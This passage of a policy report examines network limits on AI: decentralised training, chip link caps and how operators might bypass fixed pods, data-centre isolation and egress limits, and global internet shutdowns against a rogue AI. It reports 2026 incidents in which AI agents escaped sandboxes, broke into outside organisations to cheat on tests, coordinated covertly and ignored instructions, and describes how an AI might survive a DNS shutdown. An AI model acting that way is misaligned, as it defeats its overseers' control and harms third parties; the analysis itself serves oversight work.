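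6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

Decentralised training runs are still small compared with those used for the leading models. Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs up to December 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Covenant-72B falls within that range. The leading developers have probably done bigger runs since Grok 4.

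Decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown about 5-fold. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts that this will happen, mainly because organisers would struggle to collect enough chips. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, comparable to the training of GPT-4. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach the frontier of 2025. Epoch AI is fairly optimistic about bandwidth, and thinks that existing techniques could together support much larger runs.

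Reinforcement learning, the latest stage of training, needs even less communication. Developers give a model many problems, let it attempt them, and reward the reasoning that leads to correct answers. Most of the computation is inference, which generates the attempts. A distant machine needs a copy of the weights, which can be a few updates out of date, and sends back only text. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 collected attempts from more than 800 machines to improve a model of 32 billion weights. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. A limit that blocks gradients but lets text through would not stop machines from generating attempts, although it could delay the delivery of new weights.

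All these runs used public connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such community projects from training by a single large company across its own data centres. A company would do this mainly to get enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that five gigawatts is hard to supply in one place and easier to supply across several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, though Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

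A company like this would lay or lease its own fibre between the sites. Slowing the public internet would not affect those cables, so a restriction would have to cover private links as well. Such a company also has the chips that community projects lack. Link speed is therefore a weaker obstacle for a large developer or a government than one might infer from volunteer training runs.

### The A800 and H800

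The United States has already tried to restrict AI chips partly by the speed of their links. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it met thresholds for both the speed of its arithmetic and the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second, the same rate as Nvidia's A100.

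Nvidia responded within about a month by offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with its links slowed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Both chips were as fast as the originals at the kind of arithmetic that AI models use. Exporters needed no licence for them because neither met the second test.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and published the details in December 2024. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens and took less than two months. Counting only the weights in use, the same rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or seven times as many as Covenant-72B. V3 matched some of the best American models of the time on many tests.

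Its engineers put a lot of effort into communication between chips. They arranged the calculation so that chips could send data while they worked, and sent each token to at most four servers to reduce traffic between them. They also avoided a common way of splitting layers across chips because it needs very fast links. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip (15 per cent) to handle communication, although H100s would also have needed some of them for this.

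By then the Commerce Department had changed the rule. In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test and began judging chips by their total arithmetic performance and their performance per unit of area. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia reversed its approach with its next chip for China, the H20, which kept the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second but did only about a seventh as much arithmetic.

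This episode shows that a mild restriction failed to keep a skilled developer from training a strong model, and that a threshold with two tests encourages chipmakers to design around the easier one. People sometimes also take it as proof that restricting links does not work, but the cap of 400 gigabytes per second (3,200 gigabits per second) was thousands of times faster than the links used in the internet training runs described above. The cap also applied to links inside a server. DeepSeek's servers exchanged data with one another over standard data-centre equipment, at about 400 gigabits per second for each chip. The company had all its chips in a fast cluster, so it never had to train across distant sites.

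DeepSeek did not publish a matching run on H100s, so nobody can say how much the slower links delayed it. Its model design and use of low-precision arithmetic saved compute regardless of the links. Chinese developers also had chips from other sources. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites analysts' estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. It adds that Huawei allegedly obtained over two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. These other factors make China's progress in those years poor evidence for or against the idea that slower links hold back AI training.

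### Fixed sets of chips

In 2024, researchers at RAND led by Gabriel Kulp proposed a much stricter limit, called the "fixed set". The manufacturer would assemble each fixed group of chips into a pod, with fast links inside and a very slow link to everything outside.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains how this could work. A secure component in the hardware checks which chips are present and whether anyone has changed their software, and disables them if it finds tampering. Under the looser alternative, an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity, and chips verify one another before exchanging data. Only a trusted body such as a regulator can raise the number that may connect. Either version could use encryption and give chips keys only for their approved partners. The H100 can already encrypt the data it exchanges with the server's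 main processor, but encrypting its direct links to other chips would probably require extra hardware.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests requiring data centres to use slow cables or keep pods physically apart, with cameras and inspections to check compliance. Regulators could start with this simpler approach because it needs no new chips, but they would have to supervise each building continuously. Limits built into the chips would be more durable but would probably take several years to develop.

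The most serious objection is that DiLoCo lets a pod do 500 steps on its own, so it needs the outside link only occasionally. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concludes that this undermines the proposal's core premise. Pods would also have enough memory for large models. Scher and Thiergart's 128 chips have 80 gigabytes each, or about 10 terabytes in total. Conventional training needs around 16 bytes of memory per weight, so one pod has room for a model of several hundred billion weights, though intermediate results would take up some of that space.

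A supporter can reply that regulators should make the outside link slower. At 1 megabit per second, sending the 200-gigabyte update takes 18.5 days, and plain DiLoCo runs more than 300 times slower than it would with no waiting. But if the developer also compresses each update a hundredfold, which is less than Covenant-72B's figure, the transfer takes 4.4 hours for every 83 minutes of work, and the run is only about four times slower. Joining a thousand pods might slow the run by another factor of four, if Epoch AI's extrapolation holds. The combined slowdown of roughly 16 times is far less than 300, but it would still put a frontier run out of reach for many developers. The real slowdown could be much worse, because no published run has combined such heavy compression with so many steps and so many sites.

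The cap cannot fall much further without hurting ordinary users. At four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, which is already tight for 128 busy chips. Images and video need far more bandwidth. But a link this slow would also hamper distributed reinforcement learning. If the cap applies to incoming data too, a fresh copy of INTELLECT-2's 32 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take about six days to reach a pod.

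Operators could also cheat, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that they might not have to break into every chip to do so. Each pod could average its gradients internally and pass the result through a few compromised devices, which would act as a bridge to other pods. An operator could also route data through the servers' main processors instead of the chips' own links. That would slow training somewhat, and designers could slow it further by adding delay to those connections. The defence against a bridge is inspection and tamper-proof enclosures, which have to work for as long as the pod exists.

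Operators also need to replace broken chips, and any procedure for adding a new chip to a pod could also be used to add an unapproved one. *Agora* notes that Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from chip or memory faults. That run used about 16,000 chips, so a pod of 128 would have had around three interruptions in the same period. The adjustable cap handles replacements more easily, but it needs a secure way to change limits remotely, which is an open research problem. Neither design restricts the millions of chips already installed, except where inspectors can control the cables.

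*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends fixed sets only alongside measures that track or limit total compute over time. A developer could split one large run into many small jobs, each within the rules, and inspectors who checked only the links might never notice. Counting all the operations a developer's chips perform would catch this, however little the pods communicate. But the count would have to cover every site the developer uses, including any abroad, so it would depend on the kind of international agreement that Scher and Thiergart have in mind.

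## What happens when the data centre itself is cut off?

Capping the links between pods makes large training runs harder. Cutting a data centre off from the outside world does not affect those links, so it slows developers only to the extent that their work depends on the external connection. It mainly protects against a rogue AI and theft of the weights.

### Four grades of isolation

The strictest grade of isolation is an air gap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a leading AI company could build one. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the top of a scale that RAND proposed in 2024. It is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, whose biggest operations Thiergart and colleagues compare to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their standard is still a first draft, and they want companies to be able to reach SL5 by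 2028 or 2029.

Under the draft, a company trains its models and uses them internally on a network with no outside connection. Smaller "weight enclaves" within that network hold the weights and the systems that need direct access to them. An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and hardware limits how much data can leave it for the rest of the isolated network. The AI carries out experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves. Researchers can work from another city if they sit in an equally secure room with an encrypted link to the data centre.

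Behind an air gap like this, a company can still train a model, study it and use it for research, but it cannot sell access over the internet, and its agents cannot search the live web. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all new data in a staging area until automated checks and a human reviewer have cleared it, though they admit that current methods cannot reliably catch data that a skilled attacker has tampered with. Air gaps have also failed before, as when the Stuxnet worm got into the control systems of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which had no internet connection.

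A one-way link, or data diode, lets data through in a single direction. It is typically an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If it points inwards, the data centre can receive software updates and new training data, but nobody can send model weights out through it and an AI cannot use it to act on outside computers. If it points outwards, investigators can read the monitoring logs, but nobody can use the link to send instructions in. Most internet use needs traffic in both directions, so an inward link would be very limiting. A browser has to send a request before it gets a page, so people outside would have to guess which pages the AI will need. Customers could send in questions but could not receive answers over the link.

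An allowlist is less drastic, because researchers and agents can still reach a few approved services, such as a store of software packages. But each of these services is a computer with its own faults and often its own connections. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited its training environment's connections to a few services for metrics, logging and authentication (checking who may log in), then had AI agents attack the setup. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities giving limited internet access in almost all of these services.

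An egress limit, the mildest of the four, caps how much data can leave the data centre but need not restrict where it goes. Customers can use the model as usual and engineers can work from home. Because a model's weights are much larger than its answers, the limit can hold back the weights while letting the answers through. It does very little to stop an AI from acting on the outside world, because logging in to someone else's server takes only a few kilobytes. A company worried about both problems also needs an allowlist.

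### How long can an egress limit hold back the weights?

An escaped copy could run on a couple of rented servers, so it matters a lot whether the weights can leave the data centre. A 1-terabyte weights file is 8 trillion bits, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in about 13 minutes. That is probably too fast for anyone to respond.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single wire that carries at most 100 gigabytes a day. That is about 9 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, and a 1-terabyte file would take 10 days to send. If the hardware enforces the cap, even an intruder with full control of the chips could not send the file faster. The delay gives staff time to notice and stop the leak, but it helps only if someone is monitoring the connection.

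Unfortunately, the limit cannot be lower than the amount of data that customers need. Suppose the weights take up W terabytes, the provider sends its customers U terabytes of text a day, and compression shrinks that text to a fraction c of its original size. The lowest workable limit is then c × U a day, and the longest delay it can guarantee is

W ÷ (c × U) days.

Rinberg and colleagues put both W and U at roughly 1 terabyte for OpenAI, which gives one day without compression. Their estimate of U is shaky. They start from about 1 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. They count two bytes per token, treat half the tokens as output, and guess that OpenAI handles four times as much. These figures give 4 terabytes, not 1. But a commenter on their post thinks only about a tenth of tokens are output, which would reduce the total to 0.8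 terabytes. The same commenter suggests that a large data centre now sends out between 1 and 10 terabytes of text a day, and that a leading model also takes up between 1 and 10 terabytes.

Compression helps a lot. A language model predicts each next token, and a token that it predicts well takes hardly any space to record. The data centre can therefore compress its answers with a small, harmless model, and a computer outside can restore the exact text with a copy of that model. In Rinberg and colleagues' tests on real chatbot conversations, this shrank the text to 18 per cent of its size, or to 9 per cent when they tuned the small model to the topic. The formula then gives:

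| Size of weights | Text sent per day | Text compressed to | Longest guaranteed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 100% (no compression) | 1 day |
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 18% | 5.6 days |
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 9% | 11 days |
| 1 TB | 10 TB | 9% | 1.1 days |
| 0.1 TB | 1 TB | 9% | 1.1 days |
| 10 TB | 1 TB | 9% | 111 days |

The delay shrinks in proportion as traffic grows or models get smaller. Traffic has been growing quickly. By the commenter's figures, Google processed twice as many tokens in July 2025 as in May. Companies also sell small models alongside their largest, and a small model's weights leave sooner. The limit protects other small secrets even less. In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, an office runs a public model with a private 100-megabyte add-on and sends out 1 gigabyte a day, so the add-on could leave in 2.4 hours.

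More extreme compression may become possible. Rinberg and colleagues had a small model attempt a problem and then ask a much stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, so the stronger model's reply was only ten bits long. This fixed between 23 and 72 per cent of the problems the small model got wrong on easier tests, and between 7 and 38 per cent on harder ones. They do not consider the method ready for real use because it often fails.

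The formula also assumes that stolen data fills the whole line. If it did, customers would stop getting answers and, as another commenter points out, someone would surely notice. A hidden leak can use only the spare capacity. If the limit is 1.25 terabytes a day and customers use 1 terabyte, a 1-terabyte file would take four days to steal instead of less than one.

Thiergart and colleagues also rely on an egress limit, as the last defence around each enclave if everything else fails. They acknowledge that this assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that the company otherwise needs other controls. To reduce how much has to leave, they suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and moving systems that handle a lot of data inside the enclave. Their main concern is a company close to automating AI research, which would gain more from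 using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Such a model has few outside users, so its egress limit could be very low, though keeping the limit low is much harder for a popular chatbot.

Anthropic has already introduced egress limits, as Rinberg and colleagues note. When the company announced them in May 2025, it called them preliminary and said it expected to lower them until even an intruder who had broken into much of its system would find it very difficult to take the weights before staff noticed. It gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot work out how long it would delay a theft.

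### The debate about keeping an AI in a box

In 2002, long before anyone could build a dangerous AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tried to show by role-play that human guards would be a weak point in containing one. He played the AI in a private text chat, and another person played the gatekeeper who had to keep it contained. The gatekeeper had $20 at stake and Yudkowsky had nothing. The gatekeeper let him out. Yudkowsky later lost two games for higher stakes, and he has never published the conversations. The games are therefore only weak evidence, but they suggest that people who are sure they would refuse to release an AI can be wrong.

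In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided boxing into physical containment, such as keeping a system off networks, and limits on the information it may give out, since people who read its answers may act on them. He thought such measures could help for a while but could not replace giving the system acceptable goals.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are more dismissive. In the book's online supplement, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they accept that a computer buried under metres of concrete would be safe, but say it would also be useless. They argue that if the AI may talk to only one person, and she wants it to invent a new technology, she will have to carry out steps she does not fully understand, and the AI can then act through her. Any channel that allows useful work can therefore also allow harmful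 work, even if the AI is not persuasive.

Another objection is that companies will not isolate their systems anyway. An AI that can read email and browse the web earns more money, and a company that isolated its own would lose out to a more reckless competitor.

The first objection seems right about a finished system that is far more capable than its users. It is weaker where people can check the output without trusting the AI, as with a mathematical proof that ordinary software can verify. It mostly does not apply to a model still in training, which does not need to affect the world yet and can practise on copies of websites and simulated companies. Developers also know least about a model at this stage. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Isolating a model during training gives developers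 time to find faults before it can affect the outside world. Once the company releases the model, the objection applies again.

The second objection has held up less well. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had removed live internet access from some of their most important internal work. But they did this only after their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and the products they sell still use the internet.

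### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's best-known incident involved agents that were not supposed to have internet access. They worked in sandboxes, which are virtual computers cut off from other systems, but they could fetch software through an internal service that did have a connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during training in May and June, agents exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. In July, during cybersecurity tests, agents broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network.

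The agents were mostly trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. When agents could not solve a task, they looked for the solution in places they had no permission to enter.

An agent first got unintended internet access on 26 May, but the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the whole affair came 54 days later, on 19 July. Some staff had seen signs of it in late May, and others closed some of the gaps in early July, but those responding in July did not realise the extent of the problem. A limit of 100 gigabytes a day would let through 5.4 terabytes in 54 days. These agents were looking for test answers, not their own weights, but an egress limit that would delay the theft of weights by ten days is too loose for a company that takes seven weeks to understand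 a breach.

The company had not switched on its monitoring of the agents' reasoning for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also found the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and harness of the public ChatGPT. Good monitoring and a safer setup might therefore have prevented much of the harm without stricter isolation.

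Agents on separate tasks shared discoveries, divided up work and pooled the computing power of their runs, all through a service within OpenAI's network. A better barrier around the data centre would not have stopped this. Network connections within a data centre can give an AI more compute and more coordination, so to prevent this an operator also has to isolate the tasks from one another.

In other cases people had left a connection open, so the models did not have to break out. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The day before, the testing company Irregular had told OpenAI about a similar mistake. Irregular had set OpenAI's models an exercise against a fictional target and told them they had no internet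 access, but they did, and the target's name happened to match a real web address. A model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

Anthropic then looked beyond its cybersecurity tests and published its findings on 9 October. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes them. Claude models had run commands on a university's server, submitted a form they had been told not to submit, and accessed data behind paywalls. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The tasks involved using the web, so an allowlist would have had to permit that use or Anthropic would have had to drop the tasks.

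By September, OpenAI had replaced live internet access in frontier training with what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of many web pages in which agents can practise searching and using applications. On 20 September a research model found a way out through a configuration error and, according to Business Standard, reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for other gaps. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that the agents found several serious flaws, but no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding it from the monitors.

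Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

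### Did the pauses slow development?

OpenAI described its summer interruptions in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its later post *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date on which its largest training run went ahead, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the September pause. Together with Anthropic's change in October, they make up this record:

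| When | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| From about 20 July | OpenAI: frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Limited code execution returned "fairly quickly"; much of the work on Astra, its next model, was still waiting on 18 August |
| Before 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
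| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Less than six weeks from the discovery of the July incident |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| From 9 October | Anthropic: live internet access across internal evaluations | Until it can show that its safeguards are reliable |

On 1 October OpenAI resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It did not restore live internet access in training, and it has set no date for doing so.

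Outsiders cannot measure how much all this slowed OpenAI down, because they don't know when it would otherwise have released GPT-6 Astra. The model began to reach customers on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no number for either. The two training pauses with known lengths add up to 25 days, which would be the delay if each day of pause set the next model back by a day. The real delay may have been shorter, since Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued in August. It may also have been longer, because work resumed gradually and the company moved staff from research to security.

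The pauses also came mostly from building better isolation in a hurry. Working offline afterwards may be much less disruptive. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI now says training and most testing do not need the live internet. The company has an interest in playing down the disruption, but also a strong commercial reason not to handicap its own models. The tests that do need live access are presumably those for which a stored copy is a poor substitute, such as those involving websites that change from hour to hour.

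OpenAI estimates that its new monitors use about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference they monitor. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 83 per cent of the compute (1 ÷ 1.2) for the inference itself. A developer that trusted its isolation completely could monitor less and save some of this compute, but OpenAI's experience in September is a good reason not to.

A full air gap would probably cost more than an offline world. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* (Lowyat.NET, 2026) relays comments that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made to Fortune. He said that an air gap would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the expense. Thiergart and colleagues describe a design that would avoid some of this cost by letting researchers work from secure offices elsewhere. But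 they are not sure that anyone can protect the long-distance links against a hostile state, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each line.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would most burden a company that trains one model at several sites. Each enclave has to stay within a single facility, enclaves may not connect directly to one another, and any transfer above the egress limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible. They mention one speculative alternative for reinforcement learning, in which couriers carry updates between sites once a day. If a training step takes 10 seconds, each site would take 8,640 steps between exchanges, about 17 times as many as in Douillard and colleagues' main DiLoCo experiment. A company that adopted SL5 to protect its weights would therefore also accept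 a limit on multi-site training much like the one that supporters of fixed sets want regulators to impose.

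## Could anyone switch off the whole internet?

Isolating a data centre does not affect copies of an AI that have already left it. If a rogue AI had spread to machines in many countries, the most drastic way to stop it spreading further would be to shut down the internet everywhere. Governments have often shut off the internet inside their own borders, but nobody has tried it worldwide. The evidence on a global shutdown therefore comes from technical analysis and these national shutdowns.

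Vermeer has analysed a global shutdown most directly. He asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and threatened an imminent catastrophe. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and anything that would need long negotiations with other governments. His findings therefore apply to the hardest version of the task, and countries that had prepared a shutdown together might do better.

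### Withdrawing the routes

One way to switch off the internet is through BGP, the system networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. If all the Tier 1 networks, the backbone companies that can reach the whole internet through free agreements with one another, withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. To shut down the rest, every other autonomous system would have to do the same, and Vermeer puts the total at about 200,000.

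The backbone companies could also reject all new routes while continuing to advertise old ones that no longer work. CenturyLink, an American backbone company, accidentally kept advertising dead routes in August 2020. The outage lasted about five hours, but global traffic fell by only a few per cent because other networks carried the rest.

Vermeer lists three assumptions that would have to hold:

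- The US government could take control of all or nearly all the Tier 1 networks in the world at the same time.
- Stopping those networks would be enough, because the AI could not build fast new routes through smaller or private ones.
- The companies could stop routing quickly once the government was in control.

The first looks false without foreign help. Nobody publishes a list of Tier 1 networks, but Vermeer thinks most are based outside the United States. If the US government could compel only the American ones, it might cut the country off from the rest of the world while the AI kept running abroad. Vermeer also doubts the second, since a capable AI might set up routes through systems it controlled. The third is more plausible because route changes spread within minutes, although monitoring systems might detect such a large anomaly and automatically reverse it.

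Private networks are another gap. Traffic between two machines inside one company's network does not depend on the routes that company announces to neighbouring networks. Copies of an AI running inside a big content company with its own undersea cables could keep communicating around the world after the Tier 1 networks had stopped, unless the company also cut its internal links.

*Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that would involve far fewer organisations. BGPsec is a security extension that makes networks sign their route announcements, using certificates from a hierarchy headed by five regional registries, roughly one per continent. If a registry revoked a network's certificate, every other network using BGPsec would reject its announcements. To use this method, a government would need either the cooperation of a handful of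 registries or their stolen keys. The registries generally update their lists of revoked certificates once a day, and networks typically refresh their copies every 1 to 24 hours, so a revocation could take up to two days to spread.

But few networks use BGPsec. Rothenberger and colleagues assume for their analysis that every network uses it and none can go back to ordinary BGP. Vermeer cites a 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security initiative, in which only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested an early version. Today, a mass revocation would not affect most networks, and the rest could switch off the checks.

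### Disabling the name directory

Vermeer finds DNS the easier target. Nine of the 12 organisations that operate its root servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. The nine include NASA, the Defense Department and the Army's research laboratory, so the US government already controls some of the servers.

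Shutting down the root server system would require all 12 operators, however. A computer looking up a name needs an answer from only one root server, so the three foreign operators could probably keep the system going. Each operator would also have to shut down all its server copies around the world.

Shutting down the root servers would take effect slowly. They hold the addresses of the next directories down, such as the ones for .com and .dk, not those of individual websites. Internet providers' computers store these addresses temporarily, so they rarely need to contact the root. Rothenberger and colleagues found that the root's security records stay valid in storage for 24 or 48 hours, depending on the type. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. Even then, administrators who keep a copy of the whole root file could keep lookups working, because the directories below the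 root would still be running.

A DNS shutdown would stop a rogue AI only if such stored copies were inadequate and the AI depended on names. Vermeer doubts that a clever AI would, since it could use numerical addresses instead. A million of these take up about 4 megabytes, and copies of an AI that only had to reach one another would need far fewer. The AI could also download the root file, which is public and only about 2 megabytes, before anyone disabled the servers. The people hunting it would lose email, video calls and most websites unless they had made the same preparations.

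Disabling DNS might still cut an AI agent off from some services. A harness normally contacts a commercial model by domain name, and cloud services often change their IP addresses. An unprepared agent would lose these services along with everyone else, and it would struggle to rent new servers. Disabling DNS might therefore stop a careless agent or slow a population of agents that relies on commercial services, but the adversary Vermeer has in mind would probably get around it.

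DNS also has a security extension, DNSSEC, with a single master key. Anyone who stole or commandeered that key could in theory break lookups worldwide, but only those that check DNSSEC signatures. In 2017 that was about 13 per cent of lookups, according to Rothenberger and colleagues. The key's operators keep it on special hardware in several guarded facilities. If all that hardware became inaccessible, five of seven designated people would have to help reconstruct the separate key that unlocks its backups. The operators' emergency plan is to publish a temporary replacement master key within 48 hours, though software that cannot update itself would take longer to recover.

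### Disconnecting exchanges and cables

Changes to BGP and DNS leave the cables in place, so an AI might find a way to keep using them. Physical disconnection would be more reliable if anyone could do it. Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection is impossible in any useful time, because it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement between countries. In NYU Tandon's *What would it take to shut down the entire internet?*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says a shutdown would be about as hard as closing all the roads in the world.

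A partial disconnection is more realistic because exchange points in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Virginia carry a disproportionate share of traffic. By one estimate, 50 to 70 per cent of internet traffic in 2016 passed through the data centres of Loudoun County, Virginia, though that figure is old and hard to check. Vermeer thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic.

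More than a thousand other exchange points would remain, along with private links, connections within countries and satellites. Routers would try to redirect traffic through them, and Vermeer expects the internet to slow down rather than stop.

Slowing the internet by cutting the big cables could delay the spread of a very large AI model but would barely affect coordination between copies that already exist. Over a link of 10 megabits per second, a terabyte of model weights takes about nine days to send, while a page of instructions takes a few thousandths of a second.

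| Method | Who has to act | Time to take effect | What would still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing BGP routes | Nearly all Tier 1 networks, in several countries | Minutes, if nothing reverses the change | Traffic within a network, private links, some smaller networks |
| Disabling the DNS root | 12 operators in four countries | About a day | Anything that uses numerical addresses or a stored copy of the root file |
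| Disconnecting exchanges and cables | Staff at 10 to 20 big exchanges and many cable landings for a major disruption; thousands of people for more | Too long for a complete cut | Private links, domestic networks, satellites |

### How governments have cut off their own countries

Rothenberger and colleagues point out that all the internet kill switches used up to 2017 were local and self-inflicted. The governments of Egypt, Libya, Syria and Iraq each used their control over internet providers to cut off their own countries. Governments have since become much better at doing this.

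Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's main internet providers withdrew about 3,500 BGP routes in less than half an hour, making about nine-tenths of the country's networks unreachable. One provider, Noor, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days. Landlines still worked, so some people used dial-up modems to connect through foreign internet providers. The government restored service on 2 February.

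Iran used the same technique for many of its networks in November 2019, but providers applied it in different ways and at different times. Filterwatch's *Iran* (2026) calls the technique blunt because it allows no exceptions. Most Iranians could still reach the National Information Network, which Iran built to keep domestic services running during such cuts.

In June 2025, during a war with Israel, Iran left its routes in place but blocked the traffic. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* (Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, 2026) reports results from censorship tests that were already running on a rented server inside the country. In the days before the shutdown, the censors blocked all the test connections that used QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic, and nearly all of one kind of DNS lookup. Anonymous and colleagues think such signs could warn of future shutdowns.

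They lost contact with the server on the afternoon of 18 June. Traffic from Iran dropped sharply at about the same time and was close to zero within seven hours. Filterwatch puts the largest fall at 97 per cent. The domestic network kept running, and people could still reach GitHub, a site for sharing software, through an address the authorities had approved. Some used the site to exchange advice on getting around the restrictions. The complete outage lasted about two days, and recovery took several more.

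Afghanistan's shutdown in September 2025 was cruder. The Taliban government had already cut fibre connections in several provinces but left mobile data on. On 29 September, it cut the whole country off in stages, and the monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity at about 1 per cent of normal. Phone calls failed too because they travelled over the same fibre. The United Nations mission switched to radio and a few satellite links. Service returned after about two days.

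Iran's shutdown of January 2026, during nationwide protests, was more thorough than its earlier ones. Traffic began to fall at 8 p.m. local time on 8 January, and PPC Land (2026) reported that it dropped by nearly 90 per cent in the first half hour. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) found that almost all traffic had stopped after two and a quarter hours. About 98 per cent of the country's ordinary routes were still in place, so the authorities could reconnect chosen users and services through a national allowlist, which Egypt's method would not have allowed.

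This time the Iranian authorities also shut down the domestic network, mobile phones and landlines. The Internet Society recorded that the websites of the country's main news agencies were unreachable. The authorities then restored some phone connections and approved a list of government sites, banks, shops and news outlets. Traffic recovered more fully from 27 January.

A second shutdown began on 28 February, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and reduced traffic to well under 1 per cent of its previous level. Cloudflare (2026) recorded a partial recovery 87 days later, on 26 May. At that day's peak, traffic reached 40 per cent of the year's maximum, and nearly 92 per cent of web requests came from Tehran.

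| Shutdown | How the government did it | Time to near-complete loss | Measured loss | What stayed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | Withdrew routes | Under half an hour | About 90% of networks | Landlines, one provider for three days |
| Iran, June 2025 | Blocked traffic, left routes in place | About seven hours | Up to 97% of traffic | Domestic network, a few approved sites |
| Afghanistan, September 2025 | Cut the fibre network | Within the day | About 99% of connectivity | Radio, a few satellite links |
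| Iran, January 2026 | Blocked traffic, left routes in place | Two and a quarter hours | Over 99% of traffic | Very little at first, then approved users and services |

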